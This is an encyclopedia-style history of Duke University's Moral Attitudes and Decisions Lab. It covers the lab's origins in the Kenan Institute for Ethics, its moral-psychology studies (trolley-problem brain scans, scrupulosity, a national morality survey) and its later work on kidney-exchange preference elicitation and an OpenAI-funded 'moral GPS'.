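# Duke University's Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab (MADLAB): its founding, people and turn to AI ethics

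## How the lab began at Duke's Kenan Institute for Ethics, 2010 to 2014

The Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab, or MADLAB, is a research group at Duke University in Durham, North Carolina. It works in moral psychology, using experiment and argument to study how people form moral judgments and act on them. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg direct the lab, and professors, postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates work together on its projects. The Kenan Institute for Ethics' *MADLAB* page lists methods ranging from surveys and brain imaging to "philosophical reflection". Since 2015 the lab has also studied whether computers can model moral judgments. It is part of the Kenan Institute, Duke's university-wide ethics institute, which had almost no research agenda for its first ten years.

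### An institute in search of research

In August 1994 Frank Kenan, a local businessman and a trustee of the William R. Kenan Jr. Charitable Trust, proposed an institute for ethics to Duke's president, Nan Keohane. According to the Kenan Institute for Ethics' own history, he feared that society was falling apart for want of "moral fiber" and wanted the Trust to do something about it. In April 1995 a consultant proposed faculty seminars, lectures and a dozen year-long fellowships. The Trust rejected the plan because it largely copied new programmes at Harvard and Princeton, and because the Trust did not think the problem was purely academic. A month later the Trust committed a $20 million endowment, on condition that Duke first experiment with an ethics programme for five years.

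The programme opened that autumn. Kenan's own accounts differ on when it became an institute. The institute's 2014 self-assessment, *Report to the External Review Committee*, gives 1999. *The William R. Kenan Jr. Fund for Ethics*, also by the institute, gives 2000, the year the Trust confirmed the endowment, which still supplies more than half of the institute's core funding.

In those years Kenan promoted academic integrity, launched ethics courses and civic projects, and advised outside partners on character education and business ethics. In its 2006 strategic plan, as the institute summarised it for the reviewers, Kenan acknowledged that it had spread itself too thin and that, having started as more of a "do tank" than a "think tank", it lacked the research agenda that would have kept professors involved. Kenan decided that it needed scholars, eleven years after the Trust had rejected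 a scholars' institute.

Kenan hired professors jointly with Duke's departments, so that each belonged both to Kenan and to a department such as philosophy or sociology. Noah Pickus, who became director in 2007, closed, merged or spun off older projects to make room. The research themes Kenan chose in 2006 were moral education and development, organisational ethics, and civic and global ethics. They did not include psychopathy, which became one of the lab's interests. Kenan left the themes loose and let them take shape around whichever faculty leaders emerged, so its research depended heavily on whom it hired.

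### A moral philosopher among the experimenters

Sinnott-Armstrong earned a bachelor's degree from Amherst College in 1977 and a doctorate from Yale in 1982, according to Duke University's *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong* profile. He taught at Dartmouth College from 1981 to 2009 and has been Duke's Chauncey Stillman Professor of Practical Ethics since 2010, in both the philosophy department and the Kenan Institute for Ethics. By the time he moved to Duke, he was also co-directing the MacArthur Law and Neuroscience Project, according to his Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics biography.

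A question in the theory of knowledge helped draw Sinnott-Armstrong to experiments. Moral intuitionists hold that some people are justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. On this view, a person can see that cruelty is wrong without needing an argument. In papers of 2006 and 2008, Sinnott-Armstrong argued against this view using findings from psychology. People's moral intuitions shift with the wording of a case or the order in which they meet several cases, although neither makes any moral difference. He argued that these framing effects make moral intuition an unreliable source of belief, so anyone who relies on it needs independent confirmation. Because using that confirmation involves an inference, he concluded that no moral intuition justifies a belief by itself.

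Philosophers have challenged the middle step of this argument. Hebert (2013), in *Sinnott-Armstrong on intuitionism*, points out that the 2008 paper draws a conclusion about all moral intuitions in all circumstances from three studies, and argues that readers who do not think the studies support so broad a conclusion can keep their intuitions. Hermann (2017) also criticizes the argument in *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*. The size of the effect matters too, since intuitions may be reliable enough if a change of wording moves one person in ten, but not if it moves half. The dispute now depends on how people judge, so a philosopher who makes this kind of argument has a reason to start collecting data.

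### Killing, letting die and the scanner

He had already begun at Dartmouth, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity. A more active region draws in more oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the change some seconds later. Researchers divide the brain image into small cubes called voxels and compare each voxel's signal during one task with its signal during another, so the results depend heavily on the choice of comparison task.

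Schaich Borg, Hynes and colleagues at Dartmouth, with Sinnott-Armstrong as last author, used the method to study the trolley problem in *Consequences, Action, and Intention as Factors in Moral Judgments* (2006). In this problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it wrong to stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path, but fewer think it wrong to divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one person. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his collaborators had found more activity in emotional areas of the brain for "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge. But the two cases differ in several ways, and the Dartmouth team wanted to examine those differences separately.

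They took their factors from three philosophical principles. According to consequentialism, we should do whatever has the best consequences overall, which in this study meant the fewest deaths. Under the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, it takes more to justify doing harm than letting it happen. Under the Doctrine of Double Effect, it takes more to justify a harm you intend, as a goal or a means, than one you merely foresee as a side effect.

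The team wrote 36 short scenarios, 24 about killing people or letting them die and 12 about damage to valued possessions. In one of the killing scenarios, you are locked in a room with a machine that holds six people. It will shoot the three on the left unless you push a button, which makes it shoot the three on the right instead. Three people die either way, so the options differ only in whether you do the harm or allow it. In one of the property scenarios, you can burn two acres of your wildflowers as a firebreak or lose five acres to a brush fire. The property scenarios involved people, choices and losses but no harm to anyone, so they matched the killing scenarios more closely than the comparison tasks in earlier studies did. Half of the scenarios used plain language and half dramatic language.

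After each one, participants answered yes or no to whether the act was wrong and whether they would do it. Greene had asked whether an act was "appropriate", which could mean legal, customary or right. The team recruited 28 people around Dartmouth and excluded four, one because of corrupted data and three because they took too long. The remaining 24 had a mean age just under 23.

When acting and not acting would kill equal numbers, participants said they would act 9% of the time, compared with 31% when acting would kill fewer. When both options were actions and only the death toll differed, they chose the lower toll 49% of the time. Intention also affected their answers, with an average across the published results for the moral scenarios of about 23% favouring the act when it used someone's harm as a means and about 36% when the harm was a side effect.

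The team had expected harmful action to activate emotional areas of the brain more than equally harmful inaction, but with the death toll held equal, the scans showed the reverse. Compared with the matching property cases, there was more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with working memory and deliberate control, and less in the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the temporal lobe, which researchers associate with emotion. Emotional areas became more active when the wish not to act conflicted with the wish to save more people, and when the scenario involved intended harm. Participants' explanations afterwards fit these results. Nearly all of them could cite some version of the rule about doing and allowing, but many could only protest about the footbridge, typically with remarks like "I don't know, it's just not right!"

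Schaich Borg and colleagues suggested that some moral rules work through reasoning and others through feeling. On this view, neither Kant, who grounded morality in reason, nor Hume, who grounded it in sentiment, was entirely right.

The statistical test for the brain scans was lenient. The team counted a cluster of ten or more voxels as active if it passed the 5% significance level, and they did not correct for testing the whole brain, arguing that the regions matched those in earlier work. That argument is weaker for the result on doing and allowing, where the activity contradicted their prediction. The labels "emotional" and "cognitive" rest on what other experiments had linked to each region, and a region can take part in several kinds of task.

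The team also searched repeatedly for a relation between brain activity and the answers people gave, but found no statistically significant one. The images give evidence about how people processed a dilemma, but do not explain why one person answered yes and another no. They also do not show who answered well. Schaich Borg and colleagues wrote that an empirical study "cannot, of course, determine which moral theory is correct".

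Cushman, Murray and colleagues (2011) note that some have read this result as support for a "rule hypothesis", on which people condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions because they apply an explicit rule. Most participants in a separate study cited such a rule, but Cushman and colleagues caution that people may invent the justification after making the judgment. Kahane (2012) found that brain differences in dilemmas like these mostly track whether a judgment is intuitive or counterintuitive, whichever moral theory it fits. That counts against any neat assignment of moral theories to brain systems, including the more careful one from Dartmouth.

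Sinnott-Armstrong kept returning to the team's 2006 conclusion that morality has no single place in the brain, only several networks. Duke University's *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong* page lists more than a dozen talks he gave between 2010 and 2013 on whether morality, or moral judgment, is unified. If judgments about killing, sex and fairness are different kinds of thing, an experiment on one of them teaches us little about the rest. A group that wants to understand moral judgment then has to study many kinds, which is roughly what the lab he set up with colleagues at Duke did.

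### From programme to lab

Kenan launched a programme in Moral Attitudes and Decisions in 2010, the year Sinnott-Armstrong's Duke chair began. The programme was a whole area of Kenan's work, and the lab was the research workshop at its centre, so 2010 may not be the year the lab was founded. No exact founding date for the lab has been found. The earliest dated document found to use the name MADLAB is the 2014 review report, which describes an already well-established lab with its own room and floor-to-ceiling whiteboards.

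Research under Sinnott-Armstrong had begun by 2010 and 2011, when the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer worked with him at Duke as a postdoctoral fellow of the MacArthur project, according to the curriculum vitae on PhilPeople. It is unclear whether anyone called the group a lab at the time.

By 2014 the lab had three directors: Sinnott-Armstrong, the psychologist Phil Costanzo and the sociologist Stephen Vaisey. Schaich Borg joined the leadership later. According to the Kenan Institute for Ethics, the lab had more than eight faculty members and postdocs and 12 graduate and undergraduate students. Members met regularly to discuss unfinished work and new papers, and planned experiments together. Their topics included moral conformity, intentions, virtue, implicit moral attitudes, psychopathy, scrupulosity, moral language and sexual morality.

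Kenan favored "vertically integrated" teams, in which undergraduates new to research worked on the same studies as full professors. It had developed such teams in two areas, one of which was its work on moral attitudes. The research also contributed to teaching. Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Scott Huettel taught a neuroethics course together that drew students from 18 majors.

More than ten scholars had visited, among them the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Julian Savulescu and the psychologist Daniel Batson. David Pizarro, a psychologist at Cornell, spent a semester of 2014 there as a visiting professor. Kenan also credited the group with over a dozen publications, five courses and more than half a dozen outside grants. Kenan compiled these figures for a review of the institute and did not name the publications. The figures are good evidence that the lab was busy, but they don't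 measure the quality of its work.

Alex Rosenberg, chair of the philosophy department, told the reviewers that Kenan "substantially multiplies the impact" of the department's research, teaching and outreach. Without Kenan, he said, the department would probably have failed to recruit two senior scholars and the strong graduate students it was attracting in ethics. He did not name the scholars, but Kenan's list of joint appointments at the time includes only two philosophers, Sinnott-Armstrong and Wayne Norman. Each held a chair in ethics that Kenan listed among its major gifts. Sinnott-Armstrong himself wrote that he would not have come to Duke without the chance to do this kind of interdisciplinary work. Kenan gathered these statements for its own review, but the hires themselves are a matter of record.

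### Scrupulosity

Scrupulosity, one item on the lab's list, is a good example of a subject that both philosophers and psychologists could study. It is obsessive moral worry, and clinicians commonly treat it as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. A scrupulous person might drive back along the same road several times to check that they haven't hit anyone, or confess the same small lie over and over. Sinnott-Armstrong gave three talks on the subject in 2013. He and the philosopher Jesse Summers then wrote *Clean Hands: Philosophical Lessons from Scrupulosity* (2019), which the Kenan Institute for Ethics includes among the lab's publications.

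Scrupulosity is awkward for moral theory because the sufferer's beliefs, such as that it is wrong to run people over or to lie, are sound. Judged by those beliefs alone, a scrupulous person seems admirable. But scrupulous people demand perfection of themselves, cannot tolerate a small remaining doubt, and may feel that a bad thought is as wrong as a bad deed. A driver who fears he has hit someone, and has gone back three times and found an empty road, has excellent evidence that nobody is hurt, but his anxiety keeps producing the doubt. This is a hard case for anyone who takes a strong feeling of wrongness as a sign that something is wrong. It is consistent with Sinnott-Armstrong's older claim that moral intuitions need checking.

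Scrupulosity also raises a problem about responsibility. According to some theories, people are responsible for what they do when they act on desires they endorse. Many scrupulous people endorse their high standards, so on this view they seem to be responsible for the hours they spend checking. Other philosophers tie responsibility to the ability to respond to reasons. By that test, the driver who cannot go home is at least partly excused. The two kinds of theory therefore disagree about scrupulosity, though they agree about most ordinary behaviour. Summers and Sinnott-Armstrong returned to the topic in a 2022 chapter, "Scrupulosity and Moral Responsibility", in a volume on agency in mental disorder.

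The lab also worked on psychopathy during this period. In his lectures, Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether psychopaths make moral judgments at all and whether they are responsible for what they do. He asked nearly the same questions about scrupulous people, who are at the opposite extreme from psychopaths, who seem to lack moral concern.

### A national survey and a summer school

Two large grants from the John Templeton Foundation, which funds research on what it calls "big questions", extended the directors' work beyond Duke. Vaisey's Measuring Morality project was the first to produce results. Researchers in different disciplines had given their own morality questionnaires to different groups of people, so nobody knew how the results were related. Vaisey put shortened versions of many of these questionnaires into one survey of American adults, which he called a Rosetta Stone for researchers.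 Each person's answers on one scale could then be compared with their answers on another.

The survey included a trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. According to the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *Measuring Morality* page, it also included scales for moral relativism, personal values, integrity, and how far people moralise politics and everyday life. The sample was 1,519 adults aged 18 to 93, according to a study summarised in the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *Measuring Morality Publications*; the review report gives 1,500. Gabhart, who later used the data, dates them to 2012 in *Religiousness and Spirituality* (2017). Vaisey made the data available to anyone who registered and agreed to send him copies of the resulting papers. Some of the questions were later added to a long-running study of the religious lives of young Americans,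 so that researchers could look for the adolescent experiences behind adult moral views.

The case for this grant was partly a criticism of work like the Dartmouth scanner study. The John Templeton Foundation states in its project description that cognitive science has "overemphasized the biological dimension of morality" and neglected culture. Vaisey and Sinnott-Armstrong directed the same lab, and to its credit, it had room for both approaches, which have different weaknesses. The scanner study's 24 young people from around one New England college do not represent the United States, and the survey of 1,519 adults, which used shortened scales, records what people say about morality but not how they reach those views.

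The second grant paid for summer seminars in neuroscience and philosophy, which Sinnott-Armstrong ran with Felipe De Brigard, a Duke philosopher who studies memory and imagination. Kenan put the grant at $2 million in the review report, while Duke Today's *A Marriage of Philosophy and Neuroscience* (2014) gives $1.8 million. The plan was for three annual 15-day seminars, each with ten neuroscientists and ten philosophers, who would study each other's field and then design experiments in mixed teams. The John Templeton Foundation expected to fund the most promising experiments and hoped for at least 20 research papers.

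Philosophers and neuroscientists had many questions in common, but Sinnott-Armstrong told Duke Today that departments compete for grant income and that experts dislike admitting an outsider can know their subject. The two groups also have different standards of evidence. Philosophers often make factual claims without citing sources, and neuroscientists often leave their assumptions unstated. He thought language was perhaps the biggest obstacle, since both groups talk about "decisions" but have different examples in mind. Asked how much anyone could learn in the 15-day summer school, he replied, "Not enough!" The seminars therefore came with advance reading, and the teams were to spend the following year running their experiments.

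The Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Neuroscience and Philosophy Project Receives Templeton Grant* presents the seminars as an extension of the lab's existing work. In it, Pickus calls Kenan's investment in the lab "an explicit strategy" for understanding how people really make ethical decisions. The first seminar was due to open in May 2016. A related charity, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, renewed the project in 2020 with a further $1,469,486 (*Summer Seminars in Neuroscience and Philosophy*). In 2022, De Brigard and Sinnott-Armstrong published a book of chapters by former participants.

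## The turn to artificial intelligence: kidney allocation as a test case, 2015 to 2021

By 2015, Sinnott-Armstrong was planning the summer seminars and also talking to Vincent Conitzer, a Duke computer scientist, about whether computers could make moral judgments. They chose kidney exchange as their test case. A patient may have a friend or relative who is willing to donate a kidney, but the patient's body would reject it. A kidney exchange matches such pairs so that each donor gives to the patient in another pair. Computers already did the matching, but somebody had to decide which patients should get priority.

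### Conitzer, Schaich Borg and the change of directors

Conitzer studied applied mathematics at Harvard and earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon in 2006, according to his biography for the 2017 AMMCS conference. At Duke he was a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy. He worked on kidney exchange and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's choices. In an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral*, he said that AI researchers could once pick any goal that made a good research problem, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. The choice of goal matters once the public uses the results. A speech recogniser built to make the fewest errors overall may work badly for speakers of a minority dialect.

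Schaich Borg, who was first author on the Dartmouth scanner study, joined them when she came to Duke. She had a doctorate in neuroscience from Stanford, and much of her research was on rats. She found that a rat will give up something it wants in order to spare another rat an electric shock. She had also worked with clinical psychopaths, who could nearly always tell her the right thing to do, "but they never did it". She concluded that feelings, and empathy in particular, are a better guide to behaviour than stated moral judgments. Duke University lists her as an assistant research professor from 2016 and an associate research professor from 2019.

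Her conclusion is in tension with the kidney studies, which record what people say about fictional patients rather than what they do. Such answers may be the right thing to measure if the aim is to tell a transplant committee what its own values imply, but they are a poor way to predict how the committee will behave.

After 2014, Schaich Borg also became the lab's co-director with Sinnott-Armstrong, replacing Costanzo and Vaisey. Neither Duke nor Kenan seems to have published a date or reason for the change. According to Duke, Vaisey has co-directed another Kenan group, the Worldview Lab, since 2018. He may have left MADLAB for the Worldview Lab, but nothing on record confirms it.

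### The first grant

The AI work began with $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology. The institute's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* names Conitzer as the primary investigator. The grant was part of the institute's 2015 round, the first of a $10 million programme that Elon Musk funded. Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,186,000 for the same purpose.

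Most AI systems chose the action with the best expected consequences and ignored other things people care about, including rights, promises, intentions and roles such as being a parent. Conitzer's team proposed to build these considerations into an AI system. They hoped that the system would act better as a result, and that people could find mistakes in their own judgments by comparing them with the system's.

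Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, describes some early results. The team used the kind of software that recommends films to try to predict an existing set of ratings, in which people had scored acts for moral wrongness from 1 to 5. The best version was right 55% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing. Blind guessing is a weak baseline, though, because if most people gave most acts the same rating, a program that always chose that rating would also beat it.

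### Game theory or examples

In a short paper, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) set out plans for a general method, so that programmers would not need a new set of moral rules for every use of AI. The two candidates they considered were extending game theory and learning from human judgments.

They introduced the game-theoretic approach with the trust game. Player 1 starts with $100 and may give up any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to player 2, who may return as much as he likes. If player 1 gives up $50, player 2 receives $150, and if he then returns $75, player 1 finishes with $125. Standard game theory analyzes the last move first. If player 2 wants only money, he returns nothing, so a player 1 who foresees this keeps her $100. In practice, people in both roles usually give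 money, probably because many of them think it wrong to take advantage of someone who has trusted them.

Making player 2 generous doesn't capture this, because what he owes player 1 depends on what she has already done for him. Conitzer had worked on a remedy in 2008. The computer first solves the game for selfish players, then changes player 2's preferences and solves it again. Player 2 now wants player 1 to get at least as much as she would have in the selfish solution, unless this leaves him worse off than he would have been in that solution. In the trust game, the selfish solution leaves player 1 with $100. If she gives up $50, the new player 2 wants to return at least $50, which still leaves him with up to $100, so she loses nothing by trusting him.

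This remedy covered only games with two players who can see everything that has happened. A deeper difficulty is that a game records who ends up with what, which leaves out some moral differences. In a trolley problem with one person on each track, for example, the two options are symmetric when drawn as a game, yet many people think diverting the trolley is wrong. Conitzer and colleagues suggested labelling one option at each decision as "passive". This would restore the distinction between doing and allowing harm that Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong had studied using brain scans. A further addition would be needed to represent what people deserve for things they did before the game began.

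The alternative was for a program to learn from examples. Researchers describe many dilemmas as lists of features, such as how many people die or who was at fault, and ask people which action is right. The program then looks for a pattern linking the features to the answers and applies it to new cases. This is more flexible, but somebody must choose the features, which is hard even in a narrow field. It is unclear, for example, whether a patient's large past donation to medical research should count in her favour. People's answers are also subject to the framing effects that Sinnott-Armstrong had used to argue against moral intuitionism. Conitzer and colleagues noted that a program meant to predict people's judgments should reproduce those effects, while one meant to judge coherently should avoid them.

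They also answered the worry that a machine taught by people can never be morally better than people. They argued that pooling many people's judgments may cancel out individual mistakes, and that the program may find principles that nobody had noticed. But pooling can cancel out only mistakes that people do not share. Conitzer himself said, in an interview that Kumar quotes, that the same exercise a hundred years ago would have produced much more racist and sexist answers.

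### From a survey to an algorithm

The kidney project followed the second plan. In the simplest case, two pairs swap kidneys. In a cycle of three, donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 1. Surgeons carry out all the transplants in a cycle at once so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Exchanges therefore keep cycles short, but a large pool still allows far more combinations than anyone could check by hand, so they use software to find the best one. In many exchanges, a committee sets numerical weights that favour some patients over others.

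In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to get those weights from the public. Rachel Freedman had worked on the project as a Duke undergraduate, and the team had presented a version in 2018. They used a form of preference elicitation, which means learning what people value by asking them to choose between options and fitting a model to their answers.

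The team began by asking 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to name four facts about patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Health affected by behaviour, such as diet and drug use, was second (53 to 5), general health unrelated to kidney disease was third (44 to 9), and having dependents was fourth (18 to 5). The team kept the top three. Age had an advantage because the instructions used it as an example. People answering an open question also name only what comes to mind, so more of them might have accepted criminal record, which got nine mentions, if the team had asked about it directly.

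The team then reduced each feature to two values, which gave eight kinds of patient. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney. Freedman and colleagues turned these 8,092 choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from match results. In this model, the chance that people choose patient A over patient B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The team set the top score at 1.

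| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
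| 70 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

A 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old light drinker, both otherwise healthy, have scores of 0.103 and 0.070, so the model gives the younger patient a chance of 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%. If the younger patient has also had skin cancer, that patient's score drops to 0.036 and the chance to about 34%.

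These scores measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much more one life is worth than another, and nobody in the survey had to weigh two patients against three. The team therefore used the scores only to break ties. The software first finds the largest number of transplants possible, treating all patients alike. It then searches again among the solutions that reach this number and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. Suppose two patients with blood type B each have a type A donor, and there is only one type A patient with a type B donor. Only one of the type B patients can swap, and the software picks the one with the higher score.

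Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, with and without the scores. Both versions matched about 61.7% of pairs. Every kind of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but with them the software matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

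The team also replaced the scores with numbers that kept the same order but hardly differed, running from 1 down to 0.993. The results barely changed, so they depend mainly on the ranking. This makes the method cruder than the scores suggest. In the example of the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old, about 40% of people would choose the older patient, but in a tie between them the software would choose the younger one every time. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) reused the Duke team's survey data to look at preferences that differ from person to person.

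### Should the public decide?

Freedman and colleagues presented the study as a test of the method and advised against using its weights in a real exchange, which would need a finer scale for age, expert advice on matters such as cancer survival, and the involvement of patients, donors and surgeons. Many people will object to letting a few hundred paid online participants decide who gets a kidney, because the participants are not doctors and may be prejudiced, and because a patient's claim to treatment should not depend on popularity. Freedman and colleagues agreed with part of this objection, but they doubted that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

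They also argued that programming in a moral theory instead of the public's views would be difficult, because ethicists disagree about which theory is right and most theories are too vague to program. On prejudice, they argued that people often disapprove of their own biases on reflection, so asking them first which features are acceptable keeps out the ones they reject. Most participants did not think race was acceptable, and the software is never given a patient's race. Sinnott-Armstrong said in his interview with Templeton World Charity Foundation that computers "can't be biased" about race if nobody enters it, but the paper concedes that subtler, hidden bias could remain.

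The best argument for the team's approach is that exchanges already make such choices. Schaich Borg said in the same series of interviews that exchanges use only medical and practical facts, but the US policy that Freedman and colleagues describe also took into account whether a patient had once donated an organ. That looks like a judgment about what people deserve, and a committee had made it with little explanation. A survey at least puts the judgment in the open, though it doesn't show that the majority's ranking is fair. The team took no position on whether exchanges should prioritise patients in this way.

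Another weakness of the survey is that its instructions described a waiting list and a single spare kidney, whereas a patient in an exchange brings a donor, whose kidney goes to somebody else. People might rank patients differently if they knew that.

### Letting people flip a coin

The survey also forced everyone to choose. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when people can decline. Duncan McElfresh was at the University of Maryland, and Lok Chan had worked on the project as a Duke philosophy student. The team gave two groups the same 15 kidney choices, describing each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependents. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient. The 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", and did so in 275 of 930 responses.

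The more popular patient got 83% of the votes when people had to choose. When people could flip a coin instead, that patient got 77% if each flip counted as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if the flips were left out. Researchers had often assumed that people who will not choose see the options as about equal, but in that case the 77% should have matched the 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the people who flipped a coin would have picked the more popular patient when pressed, so they leaned one way but preferred not to decide. The significance test pooled all the answers, although each person gave 15 of them, so it probably overstates how certain this result is.

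McElfresh and colleagues describe a pattern they saw throughout the studies. When two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four, people who must choose between them overwhelmingly give the kidney to the one who drinks less. Given the option, most would rather flip a coin. This matters for software that breaks ties by rank, because it would pass over the same patient every time for one extra drink a week.

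In a larger study, two groups of 132 people each made 40 choices. The team fitted several explanations of indecision to each person's answers. People might decline to choose because the patients are too alike, because both have strong claims or both have weak ones, or because each is better in some respect. No explanation fitted everyone. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the patients being too alike fitted best for 29, and both having strong claims fitted best for 22. A small neural network, a more flexible kind of model, fitted best for 30, but it tended to memorise the answers it had seen and did not show why people were undecided. The study did not settle what software should do on people's behalf if they flip coins for different reasons.

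### Advice for human decision-makers

The coin-flip research drew on a second grant, of $205,147, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. It funded *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence*, a project directed by Schaich Borg from July 2018 to August 2020. The emphasis had moved from making machines behave well to improving people's moral judgment. The team planned to study how ignorance, bias and fatigue distort moral judgments, measure how judgments vary between groups, combine individual and group judgments to guide social choices, and find out how to present advice so that people will take it.

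Sinnott-Armstrong described how this might work in a hospital. A committee has an hour for ten cases. A program trained on the members' past choices, and corrected for errors they would themselves admit, suggests an answer to each. If the members disagree with it on only two cases, they can spend the hour on those. They might conclude that the program is wrong, and correct it, or that they had overlooked something. This early version of what the lab later called a moral GPS was far from ready. When the team tested its predictions on visitors to a computer science conference, the predictions did better than chance, but "not as well as we would have hoped".

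Schaich Borg worried that someone with a strong moral conviction might find it hard to hear from a machine that the conviction contradicts their other values. She also saw a risk that people who relied on the program too much would get out of practice at making moral decisions themselves.

Student teams in Bass Connections, a Duke programme that puts undergraduates, graduate students and professors on the same research projects, did much of the daily work. Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)* describes three lines of work: the kidney surveys, experiments with the trust game, and surveys on when computers should make decisions at all. Kumar reports early results from the last of these, which suggested that people cared mainly about whether a computer could handle the task, and much less about fairness or harm. Most were happy to let computers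 set insurance premiums or the distance between cars.

The following year's team built a prototype website to collect moral judgments from a wider public, according to Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*. Duke University's *Jana Schaich Borg* lists another team for 2019–20. The trust game continued through every year of the work that the programme describes. The team had meant to use players' moral ratings to improve game theory, but the trust study among the results in Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Artificial Intelligence (2020-2021)* instead predicts trust from how closely people's behaviour synchronises. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the kidney surveys led Chan, the three partners and colleagues in Britain to ask the UK public which patients should get a ventilator if there were too few.

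## The OpenAI grant and the plan for a moral GPS, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI gave the lab its largest known grant for research on AI. Duke University's record of the grant, *Making Moral AI*, lists the funder as OpenAI LP and the dates as 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2026, but gives no amount. An undated Duke news story about small internal grants that had led to large outside ones, *For Duke Researchers, Internal Seed Funding Yields a Robust Harvest*, gives the amount as $1 million. According to the story, the aim was to develop algorithms that predict people's moral judgments in medicine, law and business when the morally relevant features of a case conflict. Kidney allocation has many such conflicts, as when one patient is younger and the other has children to look after.

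### What the press reported

Journalists noticed the grant in November 2024, more than two years after it began, when TechCrunch found it in a tax filing by OpenAI's nonprofit. The filing called the project "Research AI Morality". *OpenAI’s funding into AI morality research* (Currier, 2024) quotes The Economic Times, which described the project as part of a three-year, $1 million grant for "making moral AI" and said the funding would end in 2025. Some outlets mistook it for a new grant. AI News' *OpenAI funds $1 million study on AI and morality at Duke University* (2024), from late December, opens by saying OpenAI "is awarding" it.

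These details are mostly consistent. "Research AI Morality" was probably the nonprofit's name for its share of "Making Moral AI". Three years from July 2022 would end in mid-2025, as the press reported. A one-year extension would explain the later date in Duke's record, though no document confirms one. It is less clear which part of OpenAI provided the money. OpenAI LP was the for-profit arm, and the tax filing came from the nonprofit that controlled it. Perhaps the two shared the cost, or one of the records names the wrong part of OpenAI.

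heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* reported that OpenAI was paying for a professorship. This is a mistake. Duke's record lists a research grant, the university's news story describes money for a group's research, and Sinnott-Armstrong already held a chair that bears another donor's name.

Sinnott-Armstrong would not discuss the work with TechCrunch. ForkLog's *OpenAI Backs Research into AI Morality* later reported that he had declined to comment, while heise online reported him as saying that he was not allowed to talk about it. Some of the work was already public in two papers from that summer whose acknowledgments list financial support from OpenAI and Duke. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examined surveys in which the computer picks each next question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler,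 Keswani and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people's moral preferences stay the same over time.

Three more papers with the same acknowledgement followed in 2025. One reports interviews about kidney allocation, another is again about changing preferences, and *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) is about finding models that reach decisions the way people do.

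### How a moral GPS would work

The lab hopes to use this research to build a "moral GPS". A satellite navigator shows drivers the way to a destination they have chosen, and they can ignore it. In *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, a set of slides for the US National Academies, Schaich Borg explains how a moral version would work and describes it as still in development.

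As in the kidney surveys, the user first chooses between pairs of options, and the computer fits a model to the answers. The model must be interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to see and correct how it reaches a decision. This rules out most modern AI systems, even those that give good answers. Schaich Borg mentions Delphi, a 2021 system whose answers to ethical questions human raters found acceptable 92% of the time. But nobody can tell by inspecting a large neural network why it gave one answer and not another, so a user who disagreed with it would not know what to correct.

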